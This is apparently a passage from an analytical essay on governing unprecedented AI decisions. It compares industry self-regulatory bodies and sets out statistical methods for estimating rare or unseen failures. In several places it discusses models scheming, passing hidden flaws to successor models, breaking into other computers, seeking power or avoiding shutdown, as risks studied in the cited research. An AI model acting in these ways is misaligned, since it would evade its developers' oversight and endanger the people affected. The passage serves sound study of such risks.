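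The effectiveness of a self-regulatory body's rules, checks and punishments depends on two further conditions. The body needs control over entry, because a firm that can do the same work without joining can escape any punishment by resigning. It also needs a government that could back its decisions with law, or remove its authority if it was too lenient with its members. Expertise is the main reason to let an industry regulate itself. People who do the work can often spot a danger before a civil servant would, and they can change a rule faster than a legislature can.

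Several other organisations look similar but lack most of these powers. A trade association represents its members to governments and may publish advice, but members can usually ignore the advice without being expelled. A standards committee writes technical documents that anyone may adopt. In 2023, the International Organization for Standardization published a standard for managing AI within a company (ISO/IEC 42001). A company can pay an auditor to certify that it complies, or it can ignore the standard. A company ethics board advises the firm that appointed it. In 2022, Axon, the maker of the Taser, announced plans for drones armed with Tasers a few weeks after its AI ethics board had voted against even a limited trial. Nine board members resigned and Axon paused the project, but the board had no power to stop it.

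### FINRA and the brokers

AI executives most often cite the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit corporation that oversees American brokerage firms. In 1938 Congress allowed associations of brokers to regulate their members under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator. FINRA took its present form in 2007, when the main association merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange. It oversees roughly 3,300 firms and more than 600,000 individual brokers.

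FINRA has all the powers in the definition. Federal law requires nearly every firm that trades securities with the public to join, and brokers must pass examinations. The SEC approves FINRA's rules. FINRA's staff inspect firms' records, and its disciplinary panels can fine firms, expel them and bar individuals for life. In 2021 it ordered the trading app Robinhood to pay about $70 million in fines and compensation, its largest penalty at the time. A firm that loses can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court.

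Even so, FINRA has missed very large frauds. Allen Stanford sold investors billions of dollars of fraudulent certificates of deposit. A committee of FINRA's board reported in 2009 that at least five sources had told FINRA's predecessor between 2003 and 2005 that the certificates might be a fraud. Staff did not pursue the warnings properly, partly because they believed the certificates were not securities and so fell outside their authority. A body with strong powers can still ignore a danger near the limits of its authority, where many uncovered decisions in AI development would fall.

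The courts have also limited what such a body can do alone. In 2024 a federal appeals court in Washington held that FINRA probably could not expel the firm Alpine Securities before the SEC had reviewed the decision. The judges were concerned that a private organisation would be using government power without government supervision. If Congress made membership of an AI body compulsory, that body would have to answer the same objection.

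### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. A presidential commission criticised both the industry and its regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and urged the industry to set and police its own standards. By the end of that year electricity companies had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, and every company that ran a nuclear plant joined.

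The institute has no legal power to close a plant. About every two years, it sends a team that includes staff from other companies' plants to watch the operators at work for a couple of weeks. The team gives the plant a score, which the institute keeps from the public but shows to the industry's chief executives. The industry's insurer also uses the scores when it sets premiums, so a plant with a bad score pays more for insurance.

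Joseph Rees describes the hardest test of this system in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The institute had criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the plant to shut down because operators had been sleeping in the control room. Peer pressure worked only after this shutdown, when the institute's president wrote a severe letter to the owner's board of directors and the company's two top executives soon left.

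Emergency shutdowns at American reactors fell steeply over the following two decades. Nobody knows how much the institute contributed, because the regulator became stricter in the same period and every plant belonged to the institute, so there were no outsiders to compare. The institute also missed problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a football-sized hole into the lid of the reactor vessel.

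Rees argues that the companies cooperated because each believed that another accident anywhere could finish the whole industry. They also sold electricity in separate territories, so a company could send an engineer to help fix another's plant without losing customers. AI laboratories may also fear a common disaster, but they compete for the same customers and researchers, and a visitor from one laboratory would see a rival's most valuable secrets.

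### Embryo research before the statute

The case closest to an uncovered decision comes from Britain. When the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF) was born there in 1978, no statute dealt with research on human embryos. In 1984 a government committee led by the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended that Parliament create a licensing authority and ban research on embryos more than 14 days after fertilisation. The government did not act on this for years. In February 1985 the House of Commons voted 238 to 66 for a bill to ban the research altogether, but the bill later ran out of time.

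A few weeks after the vote, the Medical Research Council and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists set up the Voluntary Licensing Authority. Its chair, Mary Donaldson, was a former Lord Mayor of London, not a scientist, and its members included other lay people as well as doctors and researchers. It adopted the 14-day limit, visited clinics, licensed their work and published yearly reports.

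The authority's weakness was that nobody had to apply for its approval. It publicly disagreed with Ian Craft, a prominent fertility doctor, over how many eggs or embryos doctors should transfer to a patient, since multiple pregnancies endanger mothers and babies. It could publicly refuse its approval, but it could not forbid him to practise. Most clinics cooperated anyway, probably because a scandal would have helped the campaign for a ban.

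Parliament passed the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act in 1990, with the 14-day limit and a licensing system much like the voluntary one, and a statutory authority took over in 1991. It is impossible to know whether Parliament would have banned the research without the voluntary body, but supporters of the research could point to several years in which licensing had worked. The case suggests that a body without legal force can work for a few years if the practitioners are few, expect a law soon and fear what it might contain.

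### Responsible Care

In December 1984 a gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. American chemical companies feared many new regulations, and in 1988 their trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted a programme called Responsible Care. Members promised to follow codes on matters such as pollution and emergency planning. During the 1990s the association did not require outside inspections and apparently never expelled a company for breaking the codes.

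Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme's results in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used the federal Toxics Release Inventory, to which larger plants must report their releases of listed chemicals. Their data covered 3,606 facilities of about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and estimated how much a plant of a given size and line of business would normally release. They scored each plant by the difference between this estimate and its actual releases, then compared members of the programme with non-members over time.

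Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to join. Once the programme was running, members improved more slowly than non-members. The whole industry was becoming cleaner, so comparing members only before and after joining would have made the programme look successful. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation without explicit sanctions is hard to maintain, because firms can benefit from the programme's reputation without doing the work.

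Their design could not fully separate the effect of joining from existing differences between companies that joined and those that did not. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger dealt with this problem more directly in a 2013 study of 1,867 plants, and their result was worse for the programme. Member companies' plants released about 16 per cent more air pollution, weighted by toxicity, than comparable plants of other companies. But in a separate study, they found that membership cut accidents by more than two thirds.

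This may be because an explosion makes the news and hurts every chemical company, while a slow release hurts mostly the neighbours. If so, a similar body for AI might do well against spectacular failures, such as a model breaking into another company's computers, but badly against the flaw in the laboratory example, which passes unnoticed from one model to the next. The association has since added outside certification.

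### Licensing the engineers

These four bodies mostly govern companies. Chinmayi Sharma doubts that lawsuits alone can restrain technology companies, and in *AI's Hippocratic Oath* she argues for governing the engineers.

She first argues that control should begin with the choices engineers make about data, design and testing. Many harms come from those choices, which are made much earlier, while lawsuits and product rules deal with systems that already exist. This argument is strong, and the laboratory example supports it, because no product exists yet when the decision is made.

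Sharma then argues that companies, which control the information and the design, have commercial reasons to make bad choices. They can overrule or replace an engineer who objects. Medicine and law faced a similar conflict between business and public welfare, and societies responded by requiring a licence, letting the profession write standards and making it discipline its own members. A doctor can refuse a hospital's order by pointing to the duties that come with the licence, and the hospital cannot give the work to someone unlicensed.

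She concludes that the law should require engineers who build commercial AI products to be licensed. Licensed engineers would write technical standards for each area of use and police one another. Unlike most frontier model laws, this requirement would cover the six-person chatbot company, if renting a model and giving it a dead woman's messages counts as building a product.

The comparison with medicine is the weakest step in the argument. Doctors agreed on a good deal of knowledge before modern licensing took hold, and patients can usually name the doctor who treated them. AI researchers still disagree about how to tell whether a model is safe, and hundreds of people may work on one model. Licensing has also failed in software before. American engineering boards introduced a licensing exam for software engineers in 2013 and dropped it in 2019, after only 81 people had taken it. Few employers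 had asked for the licence, and the law rarely required it. Sharma's proposal would make the licence compulsory, but a legislature would have to agree, and one willing to do that could also regulate the companies directly.

Bryan Choi, a legal scholar who had earlier argued for treating software developers somewhat like professionals, is more doubtful about doing so for AI developers. In *AI Malpractice* (2024), he notes that courts traditionally judged doctors leniently by deferring to their customary practice. Society accepts this leniency where a service is essential, its risks are severe and nobody can define one correct way to do the job. Choi thinks AI work is not yet essential as medicine or ordinary software is, so society loses less if fear of liability makes developers hold back. He also thinks modern machine learning differs enough from conventional programming that a common standard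 of care may emerge. If AI developers were treated as professionals now, courts could be too lenient with them.

Choi's objection applies only to the liability that comes with professional status, not to licensing. A legislature could require licences, inspection and discipline while courts kept applying the ordinary standard of care. The objection doesn't rule out this version of Sharma's idea, but a new profession would still need someone to decide who knows enough to examine the first candidates.

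### What the Frontier Model Forum does

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-funded non-profit organisation, in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The Forum publishes papers on safety testing, supports research, and runs an arrangement for members to share information about weaknesses and threats. This sharing matters for unprecedented cases because one laboratory may have seen a problem that another has never imagined.

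The Forum has no inspectors and no published system of penalties, and a company does not need to be a member to train a frontier model. In July 2026, TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* described Elon Musk's xAI as the only major frontier laboratory outside the Forum, and xAI faced no consequences for not being a member. By the definition above, the Forum is a trade association, though its programme is unusually technical.

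The Dumfries House Principles have even less institutional structure behind them. King Charles III launched them in December 2026 with executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other companies. They assign developers and deployers "a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms", but their backers did not design them to shape a future regulatory system, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).

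### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's co-founder and its chief executive at the time, proposed something much closer to the definition. His essay, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, called for a standards body modelled on FINRA, funded by the industry and overseen by the American government. Independent technical experts would hold most of the seats on its board, alongside representatives of industry, government and open-source developers. The body would test the most capable models for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and deception.

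According to TechCentral, laboratories would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, models from any country would have to pass them before their developers could offer them in the United States, with exemptions for start-ups and academic systems. Hassabis wrote that industry would have to provide most of the money, because the body would need first-rate technical staff and a lot of computing power.

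The chief executives of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI responded favourably within a day. Anthropic's Amodei agreed with the direction but wanted a federal agency, modelled on the aviation regulator, to have the power to block models. Scripps News' *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* cites a Bloomberg report that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was considering a body that would report to the SEC.

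The government's role was dropped after a draft executive order did not win enough support within the Trump administration, according to Stan (2026) in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. In late September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies were going ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027. Some days earlier, OpenAI had publicly confirmed that it was working with the other two on a standards body. The details of the plans come from unnamed sources, and the body's name is tentative.

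The Authority would reportedly set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors. Nobody has announced what the Authority could do to a company that failed a test or hid an incident. By early December 2026 there was no reliable report that it had launched.

The table compares it with the earlier bodies.

| Body | Can a firm stay outside? | Inspection | Strongest punishment | Government in the background |
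|---|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA | No, with few exceptions | By its own staff | Expulsion; lifetime bans for individuals | SEC approves rules and hears appeals |
| Institute of Nuclear Power Operations | In principle, but none does | Visits by teams that include other plants' staff | A bad score, known to other chief executives and the insurer | Nuclear Regulatory Commission can close plants |
| Voluntary Licensing Authority (1985–1991) | Yes | Visits to clinics | Public refusal of a licence | Parliament expected to legislate |
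| Responsible Care in the 1990s | Yes | None from outside | Expulsion, apparently never used | Environmental agencies, with no part in the programme |
| Frontier Model Forum | Yes | None | None published | None |
| Planned Standards Authority | Apparently yes | Auditors it certifies | Not announced | None in the reported plan |

Meta is the most important company to oppose the idea. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly advised President Trump against it in a summer phone call. A headline in Tech Times UK's *Zuckerberg Privately Warned Trump on AI Regulation* (2026) summarises his warning that even a month's delay could risk the American lead over China. *Zuckerberg rejects calls for co-ordinated slowdown in AI development* (Thomas, 2026) reports that he gave a different reason in public in September. He argued that competition and liability already give each laboratory reason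 enough to be careful, and that "any lab that doesn't focus on alignment will fall behind". He added that Meta already uses independent evaluators in several areas and that other laboratories could do the same without waiting for an agreement.

A laboratory loses customers to competitors when its product visibly misbehaves, and Meta says it delayed its Muse agent to improve security. But customers cannot react to problems they never see, and liability is a weak motive where a harm is untraceable or larger than the firm can pay for. Zuckerberg's argument therefore works better for released products than for internal research. His refusal would still matter a great deal, because an authority without power over entry cannot do anything about a leading laboratory that stays away. The same problem arises with Chinese developers, and Hassabis did not explain how an American body would make them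 submit their models.

Governments could supply the missing pressure, but so far they have mostly held back. *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run* (Constantin, 2026) describes two models under consideration, neither of which puts the government in charge. The voluntary White House accord promises "independent auditors". Trump said he might set up a ten-person board to police AI safety, according to The Standard's *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data center expansion* (2026), but he did not name its members or specify its powers.

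In October, the British government's AI Security Institute offered its expertise for industry standards. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says that it does not seek to impose requirements on developers. The parliamentary Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) says that British law lacks, among other things, legal powers to get access to models, independent verification, a power to stop dangerous work, and controls on training and internal deployment.

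The reported plan for the Authority may leave that last gap open. Its tests apply before release, and the laboratory in the example is not releasing anything. Unless the Authority also writes rules for internal deployment, the laboratory could join, pass every test and still decide alone whether its model may build the next one. The chatbot company would be too small for the Authority to cover. Even if the Authority launches successfully, both decisions might therefore remain with the companies that make them now.

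### Private verifiers in California

California has taken another route with SB 813, which provides for private bodies that verify AI systems. State senator Jerry McNerney introduced the bill in 2025, and the governor signed it in 2026. The original version would have had the state's attorney general approve the private bodies and let developers choose whether to seek certification from one of them. A certified developer would have gained a defence against some lawsuits over injuries. Critics objected that a certificate could protect a company whose product had hurt somebody.

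Verification is only one of the powers in the definition. A verifier can withhold its certificate, but that doesn't stop anyone from training or using a model unless the law, an insurer or a large customer requires one. A verifier's reliability also depends on who picks it and who pays it. Before the financial crisis of 2008, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many securities that later collapsed. Verifiers that compete for AI developers' business would also be tempted to be lenient. The state can reduce this temptation by withdrawing approval from verifiers that are too lenient, if its own staff can identify them.

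### Antitrust law and joint rules

Competitors who agree on common rules risk breaking antitrust law, which forbids agreements that unreasonably restrict competition. A safety motive does not automatically excuse them. The US National Society of Professional Engineers once had a code that barred members from discussing fees before a client had chosen an engineer, and it argued that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous structures. The Supreme Court rejected this defence in 1978 because antitrust law does not allow competitors to argue that competition itself is harmful.

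One reason to be suspicious of cooperation between competitors is a 1969 case in which the Justice Department accused the big American car makers of using a joint research programme on pollution controls to delay those controls. The companies had agreed that none of them would get ahead of the others. They settled without admitting wrongdoing.

Some joint rules carry more legal risk than others. An agreement on how to test a model for hacking ability restricts competition very little, and an American court would weigh its benefits against its harms. A 2004 US law limits the damages that standards organisations can owe if they notify the authorities and follow open procedures, but it does not protect the companies that take part. In the EU, the Commission's guidelines treat open and transparent standard-setting as normally lawful if compliance is voluntary. A self-regulatory body exists to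 make members comply, so it cannot rely on that assurance. An agreement to train more slowly or delay releases would carry the most legal risk, because it limits what the companies produce.

Amodei asked for a narrow antitrust waiver in September so that laboratories could coordinate on safety. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, answered that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek exemptions while they lobby for new regulation. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports that Ferguson also warned of "moat digging", meaning that the leading firms might use the rules to keep others out.

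FINRA avoids most of this because the SEC approves its rules, and the Supreme Court has held that securities regulation can displace antitrust law where the two conflict. Government supervision makes membership compulsory, lets FINRA punish firms lawfully and shields its rules from antitrust suits. The three AI companies kept FINRA as their model but lost the government supervision that makes its powers possible. Without it, they can probably write testing standards together, but strict discipline would be risky and a joint slowdown would be riskier.

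### Who gets shut out

Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He agreed that AI needs guardrails but objected to who would write them and whose interests they would protect (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026).

Established firms and professions have misused such bodies before. In the 1970s an executive of a company that dominated the market for a boiler safety device sat on a committee of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. He helped draft a letter on the society's behalf suggesting that a new competitor's device did not meet its safety code, and his company's sales staff showed the letter to customers. The Supreme Court held the society liable in 1982. In 1987 a federal court found that the American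 Medical Association had run an illegal boycott by telling its members for years not to work with chiropractors. The association had argued that it was protecting patients.

Hassabis's design includes some protections: a mostly independent board, seats for open-source developers and an exemption for start-ups. But a start-up would lose its exemption once it became good enough to threaten the leaders, and it would then have to pass tests that they had paid for and perhaps helped to write. Hassabis also told Axios that being tested would be a "prestige kind of asset" for a laboratory, which implies that customers may think less of a company that had not been tested.

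The charge does not show that the rules would be wrong, since a test for help with biological weapons might be expensive for a small company and still be worth requiring. The boiler case suggests that exclusion would be harder if people with no stake in the market interpreted the rules, and if a rejected company got written reasons and could appeal to somebody outside the body. FINRA's members can appeal to the SEC. In the reported plan for the Authority, nobody outside the industry would hear appeals.

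## What makes a case unprecedented and how far its risk can be estimated

A firm that answers to no expert body has to judge for itself how far earlier cases can guide it. Managers often call a project unprecedented without saying in what respect. It may be new to the firm, the law or science, or it may be new in scale, and these kinds of novelty call for different responses.

The chatbot company has never sold anything to mourners, but other people have built similar products. In 2021 the *San Francisco Chronicle* reported on a man who used a website called Project December to exchange messages with an imitation of his dead fiancée. A firm can fill this kind of gap in its knowledge with little effort, by reading about earlier products and asking the people who built them.

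Whether a case is legally new is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. No court has settled who may consent to an imitation of a dead woman, but anyone can see that she might have hated the idea. A new drug can pass every legally required step and still have a side effect that the trials were too small to detect.

A project is new to science when nobody anywhere knows what it will do. The laboratory's plan comes close to that. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model can pass a trait to another model trained on its output, even when the output seems unrelated to the trait. But the laboratory's model would also shape its successor through code and the choice of experiments, and nobody has established how often a flaw would be passed on that way.

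Scale can make a familiar activity dangerous. A failure that occurs once in a million conversations will almost certainly not appear in a trial of 1,000, but it will occur about a hundred times a day in a service that handles a hundred million conversations daily.

| New to | The laboratory | The chatbot company |
|---|---|---|
| The firm | Partly: earlier models wrote code, but people ran the research | Yes |
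| The law | Mostly: California requires a procedure but sets no limits | Mostly: consumer law applies, but no rule settles who can consent |
| Science | Largely | Partly: psychologists have studied grief for decades, but hardly the long-term use of a simulated parent |
| Scale | Yes: the model would do more work than staff can read | No, as long as it has few customers |

Firms can easily confuse these. When a lawyer advises that no rule forbids a plan, managers may take that to mean the plan is safe. A founder may tell investors that nobody knows how mourners will react when she hasn't checked whether anyone does.

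### Foreseeable and unforeseeable risks

An unconsidered risk is one that the decision-makers did not think of, whether or not a proper search would have found it.

Around 1930, General Motors researchers developed Freon, a refrigerant that was neither flammable nor toxic. In 1974, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that such gases destroy the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. No safety committee in 1930 could have warned of this, because chemists did not yet know about the reaction.

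Epidemiologists had warned for years of a pandemic like COVID-19, and governments that were unprepared had overlooked the risk. The legal scholar Noam Kolt (2024), in *Algorithmic Black Swans*, nevertheless lists the pandemic among the "black swans", a term that Nassim Taleb popularised for events that lie outside normal expectations, have an extreme impact and look predictable afterwards. Taleb himself objected to calling the pandemic a black swan, as Kolt mentions in a footnote.

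Extreme events look predictable in hindsight, so it is fairer to ask what a search at the time would have found in published research, other firms' incident reports and conversations with the people affected. Courts ask a similar question when they decide what a reasonable person would have foreseen. By this test, the daughter's possible dependence on the chatbot is foreseeable. So is the danger that a scheming model shapes its successors, which Stix and colleagues described in 2025. But the laboratory cannot foresee everything a more capable model might do with abilities no earlier model had.

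### Risk and uncertainty

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the American economist Frank Knight used "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind they cannot. He borrowed the example of champagne makers, who don't know which bottles will burst but can add the loss to the price if they know that about the same share bursts every year. Econlib's *Frank Hyneman Knight* explains that firms can insure against a risk in this sense, because an insurer can work out what to charge, but not against an uncertainty. Knight thought that most business decisions were too unlike one another for anyone to estimate their outcomes by counting past cases.

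The laboratory faces both risk and uncertainty. Its model may make thousands of changes to the training code every week, so staff can check a sample and estimate the error rate. But the laboratory hands its research to a new model only once per generation, and the model is different each time, so there are no comparable cases to count. For the chatbot company, the chance that a customer will get worse is an uncertainty now, but it could become a risk once the company has a few thousand customers and keeps good records.

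### Kolt's argument

Kolt argues that AI will produce black swans, such as crop failures caused by automated farming systems. He first points out that AI systems improve in surprising ways. In one experiment he cites, a model failed at logic and mathematics questions, but researchers got it to answer them almost perfectly just by training it for longer. Developers can also miss harmful abilities they did not test for.

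Kolt then argues that the market will not correct this, since companies race one another and bear only a fraction of the harm they may cause. He finds that the legal proposals of the time neglected general-purpose systems, misuse and damage to institutions. Some of the laws described at the beginning have since narrowed these gaps. His five principles for regulators are to try to anticipate large-scale harm, use several unrelated strategies, make sure oversight can keep up with the technology, keep testing new kinds of rules, and give more weight to worst-case outcomes.

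Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues disputed the premise about sudden jumps in 2023, in a paper that Kolt cites but does not discuss. They argued that many jumps come from how researchers score tasks. Suppose a task has ten steps and counts as solved only if every step is right. A model that gets each step right 80 per cent of the time solves 11 per cent of the tasks, and one that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time solves 60 per cent. The score jumps even if the skill grows steadily. If Schaeffer and colleagues are right, developers who measure partial success will get some warning. This weakens Kolt's argument where someone is already measuring the ability, but developers would get no such warning of abilities that nobody thought to measure.

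In giving weight to worst cases, Kolt draws on the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's "maximin" principle, under which a regulator chooses the policy whose worst possible result is the least bad. Sunstein considers it a poor general guide and reserves it for cases where nobody can assign probabilities. Kolt prefers maximin to a precautionary rule that puts safety above all else, because refusing a technology also has drawbacks.

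The principle gives the chatbot company a fairly clear answer, because the worst result of launching is a customer's suicide and the worst result of waiting is that the company goes out of business. It may not give the laboratory a clear answer. The worst result of going ahead is a hidden flaw in every later model, but the laboratory's managers will say that if they wait, a less careful competitor may build models with the same flaw. Kolt wrote for regulators, who could also hold the competitor back.

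### When nothing has gone wrong yet

Surgeons face a version of this problem when a new operation has not yet seriously harmed anyone. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the "rule of three", which they took from a 1983 paper by James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand. Under this rule, if none of n patients has had a complication, one can be 95 per cent confident that the true complication rate is at most about 3/n.

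Let p be the chance of a failure in one trial. One trial then goes well with probability 1 − p, and n independent trials all go well with probability (1 − p)^n. The upper limit is the value of p at which a clean record would still happen 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

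Suppose the laboratory runs 3,000 tests and sees no failure. The upper limit on the failure rate is 3/3,000, or 1 in 1,000. At that rate, a million uses would produce about 1,000 failures. The true number might also be zero, and the test results are consistent with both.

Eypasch and colleagues applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations, none of which had reported a major blood vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb. The upper limits on the risk of such an injury ranged from 4 to 120 in 1,000 operations. They concluded that a small series provides hardly any evidence about safety.

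The calculation assumes that the testers would notice every failure. If reviewers spot only half of the flaws in the model's code, the upper limit doubles to 6/n. The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. If the 3,000 tests are rewordings of 50 basic scenarios, they may provide little more information than 50 tests would, which puts the upper limit closer to 6 per cent than to 0.1 per cent.

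Statisticians have also criticised how people use the rule. An old model with 30,000 clean tests gets an upper limit of 1 in 10,000 and a new one with 3,000 gets 1 in 1,000, even if the two are equally safe, so a manager who compares the limits is comparing amounts of testing. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that such cautious limits can backfire in further calculations, and that it is better to use everything already known about the case. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that the pessimism grows when people combine several limits. If the same 3,000 tests looked for five kinds of failure and found none, adding the five limits gives 5 in 1,000, but the limit for a failure of any kind is still 1 in 1,000 because no test failed in any way.

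Outside knowledge can also make a clean record less reassuring. If the chatbot company tried its product on 20 volunteers and none developed a serious problem, the exact upper limit on the risk would be 14 per cent. A 2017 review by Marie Lundorff and colleagues found that about one bereaved adult in ten develops prolonged grief disorder. Among 20 ordinary mourners, about two would develop it on average even without a chatbot, and the chance of seeing no cases would be only about 12 per cent. The company may have a good product, or it may have recruited unusually resilient volunteers or stopped monitoring them too soon.

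### Failures of a kind nobody has seen

The rule of three can be used only when there is a named failure to count. The statistician I. J. Good developed a way to estimate how often something entirely new will turn up. Geoffrey Sampson's *Good–Turing Frequency Estimation* gives the example of someone who logs the first thousand birds in a garden and finds 30 species, but no nightingale. A simple count puts the chance that the next bird is a nightingale at zero, which is wrong if nightingales occasionally visit.

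*The Population Frequencies of Species and the Estimation of Population Parameters* (Good, 1953) shows that if a random sample contains N animals, and n₁ species appear in it exactly once, the chance that the next animal belongs to a species not yet in the sample is about n₁/N. Good credited the paper's most important formula to the mathematician Alan Turing.

An AI company can do the same with its incident records. Suppose it has logged 200 incidents and sorted them into kinds, and 30 of these kinds have occurred only once. Each of those 30 incidents is of a kind not found among the other 199, while every other incident shares its kind with at least one more. The chance that the next incident is of an unseen kind is therefore about 30/200, or 15 per cent.

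Good regarded the estimate as reliable only when n₁ is fairly large. Even with 30 one-offs, chance alone could shift the answer by several percentage points. The result also depends on how staff sort the incidents. If they merge similar kinds until only 10 one-offs remain, the estimate falls to 5 per cent, although the model is just as dangerous. A firm should therefore settle its categories before calculating. The estimate also does not measure severity, so the 15 per cent covers a mislabelled file as well as a break-in at another company.

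The estimate is still useful as a warning. If a laboratory's log keeps filling with kinds of incident that have happened only once, the laboratory doesn't yet know what its model can do wrong, even if each kind is rare.

### When future cases stop resembling past ones

Both calculations assume that future cases will be like past ones. Statisticians express this by treating cases as independent samples from a single unknown distribution, as *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) does for the problem of unseen kinds. In the garden, this means assuming that the same birds keep visiting. Because the birds change with the seasons, a log from January is a poor guide to June.

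The legal scholar Ryan Budish (2021), in *AI's Risky Business*, describes AI technologies as "neither fixed in time nor place". Both kinds of change can undermine an estimate. Over time, the laboratory replaces its model. If the old model never broke into another computer in 3,000 tests, it may have held back, or it may have lacked the skill. If it lacked the skill, its clean record is no evidence that a more skilled successor will hold back. Greater ability also makes new kinds of incident possible, so an estimate of 15 per cent may be far too low for the next model. Further training of the same model raises the same doubt to a lesser degree.

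A new setting has a similar effect. The laboratory may have tested its model on tasks lasting about an hour, with a person watching, and may now want to let it work unattended all night. The chatbot's volunteers may have used it for two weeks, but a customer may still be talking to it on the anniversary of her mother's death, perhaps in a much worse state than any volunteer.

Failures can also come in clusters. If a thousand copies of a model share a flaw, they may all fail on the same day. An average failure rate of 1 in 1,000 could therefore be accurate but misleading, because it could describe long periods without failures followed by a disaster.

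Budish argues that numbers create false certainty here and that AI governance should rely more on discussion among the people affected. This is convincing where people disagree about what counts as harm. For example, counting cannot show whether a daughter who talks to the simulation every evening is doing well or badly. The argument is less convincing for failures that everyone would recognise, such as a break-in, because a rough figure with stated assumptions is easier to challenge than a manager's statement that the risk is low.

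### Forecasting rare behaviour

Companies test their models with hundreds or thousands of questions, but users may ask billions. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to address part of this gap in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. Most of them worked at Anthropic, and they tested the company's models.

Jones and colleagues replace a yes-or-no result with a probability. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, so researchers can calculate how likely it is to produce a particular dangerous sentence even if it never does so in the test. They call the chance that a question draws out the unwanted behaviour its elicitation probability, p. They convert each p into a score, −ln(−ln p), and take the ten highest scores in the test set. Extreme value theory gives reason to expect these scores to rise in a straight line as the logarithm of the number of questions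 grows. They fit the line and extend it to more questions than they tested.

In practice, each time the number of questions grows tenfold, the power of ten in the worst question's odds shrinks by the same proportion. Suppose the worst of 100 questions has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of drawing out a dangerous answer, and the worst of 1,000 has a chance of about 1 in 30,000. The powers of ten are 6 and about 4.5, a drop of a quarter. Two more drops of a quarter give about 3.4 for 10,000 questions and 2.5 for 100,000, or roughly 1 chance in 340. This estimate can be made even if none of the 1,000 test questions has ever produced a dangerous answer.

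Jones and colleagues first tested the method on requests for instructions to make ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. They had a model write 100,000 requests for each, then used 100 to 1,000 of them to forecast the worst among 10,000 to 90,000 others. On average, their forecasts were wrong by 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 powers of ten for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Their forecasts came within a factor of ten of the truth 72 per cent of the time. Unless these figures cover different sets of forecasts, the rest must have missed by more than a thousandfold on average. The probabilities were very small, so many of these misses would not have mattered much.

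For safety, the direction of the error matters more than its size. The new method underestimated the danger in 34 per cent of cases, while the bell curve did so in 72 per cent.

Many questions that each look almost harmless can together carry a high risk. If 100,000 questions each have a 1 in 50,000 chance of drawing out a dangerous answer, the chance that at least one does so is 86 per cent.

The second main test concerned misaligned actions, such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Jones and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 100,000 different sets of background instructions, for example to act as a health assistant, and asked it multiple-choice questions. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 0.05 on average, against 0.12 for the bell curve. Where no instructions in the small test had made the bad choice more likely than not, the errors were 0.14 for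 their method and 0.18 for the bell curve, so the advantage was smaller in the cases where a company would need a forecast. The method's estimates of how often such instructions would turn up later were off by about elevenfold on average, against more than ten thousandfold for the bell curve. But Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a model's answers to multiple-choice questions may not match what it does when it can act freely.

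The researchers extrapolated by a factor of at most 1,000, because checking larger forecasts would have cost too much. They believe the method would extend to billions of questions, but they did not test this. They also drew their test questions and later questions from the same source, whereas real attackers change their approach when one fails and real users find new purposes for a model. The method can only estimate the probability of a behaviour someone has already named, so it can show that a known danger is more likely than it seems but cannot reveal one nobody has considered.

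### Using the numbers in an approval

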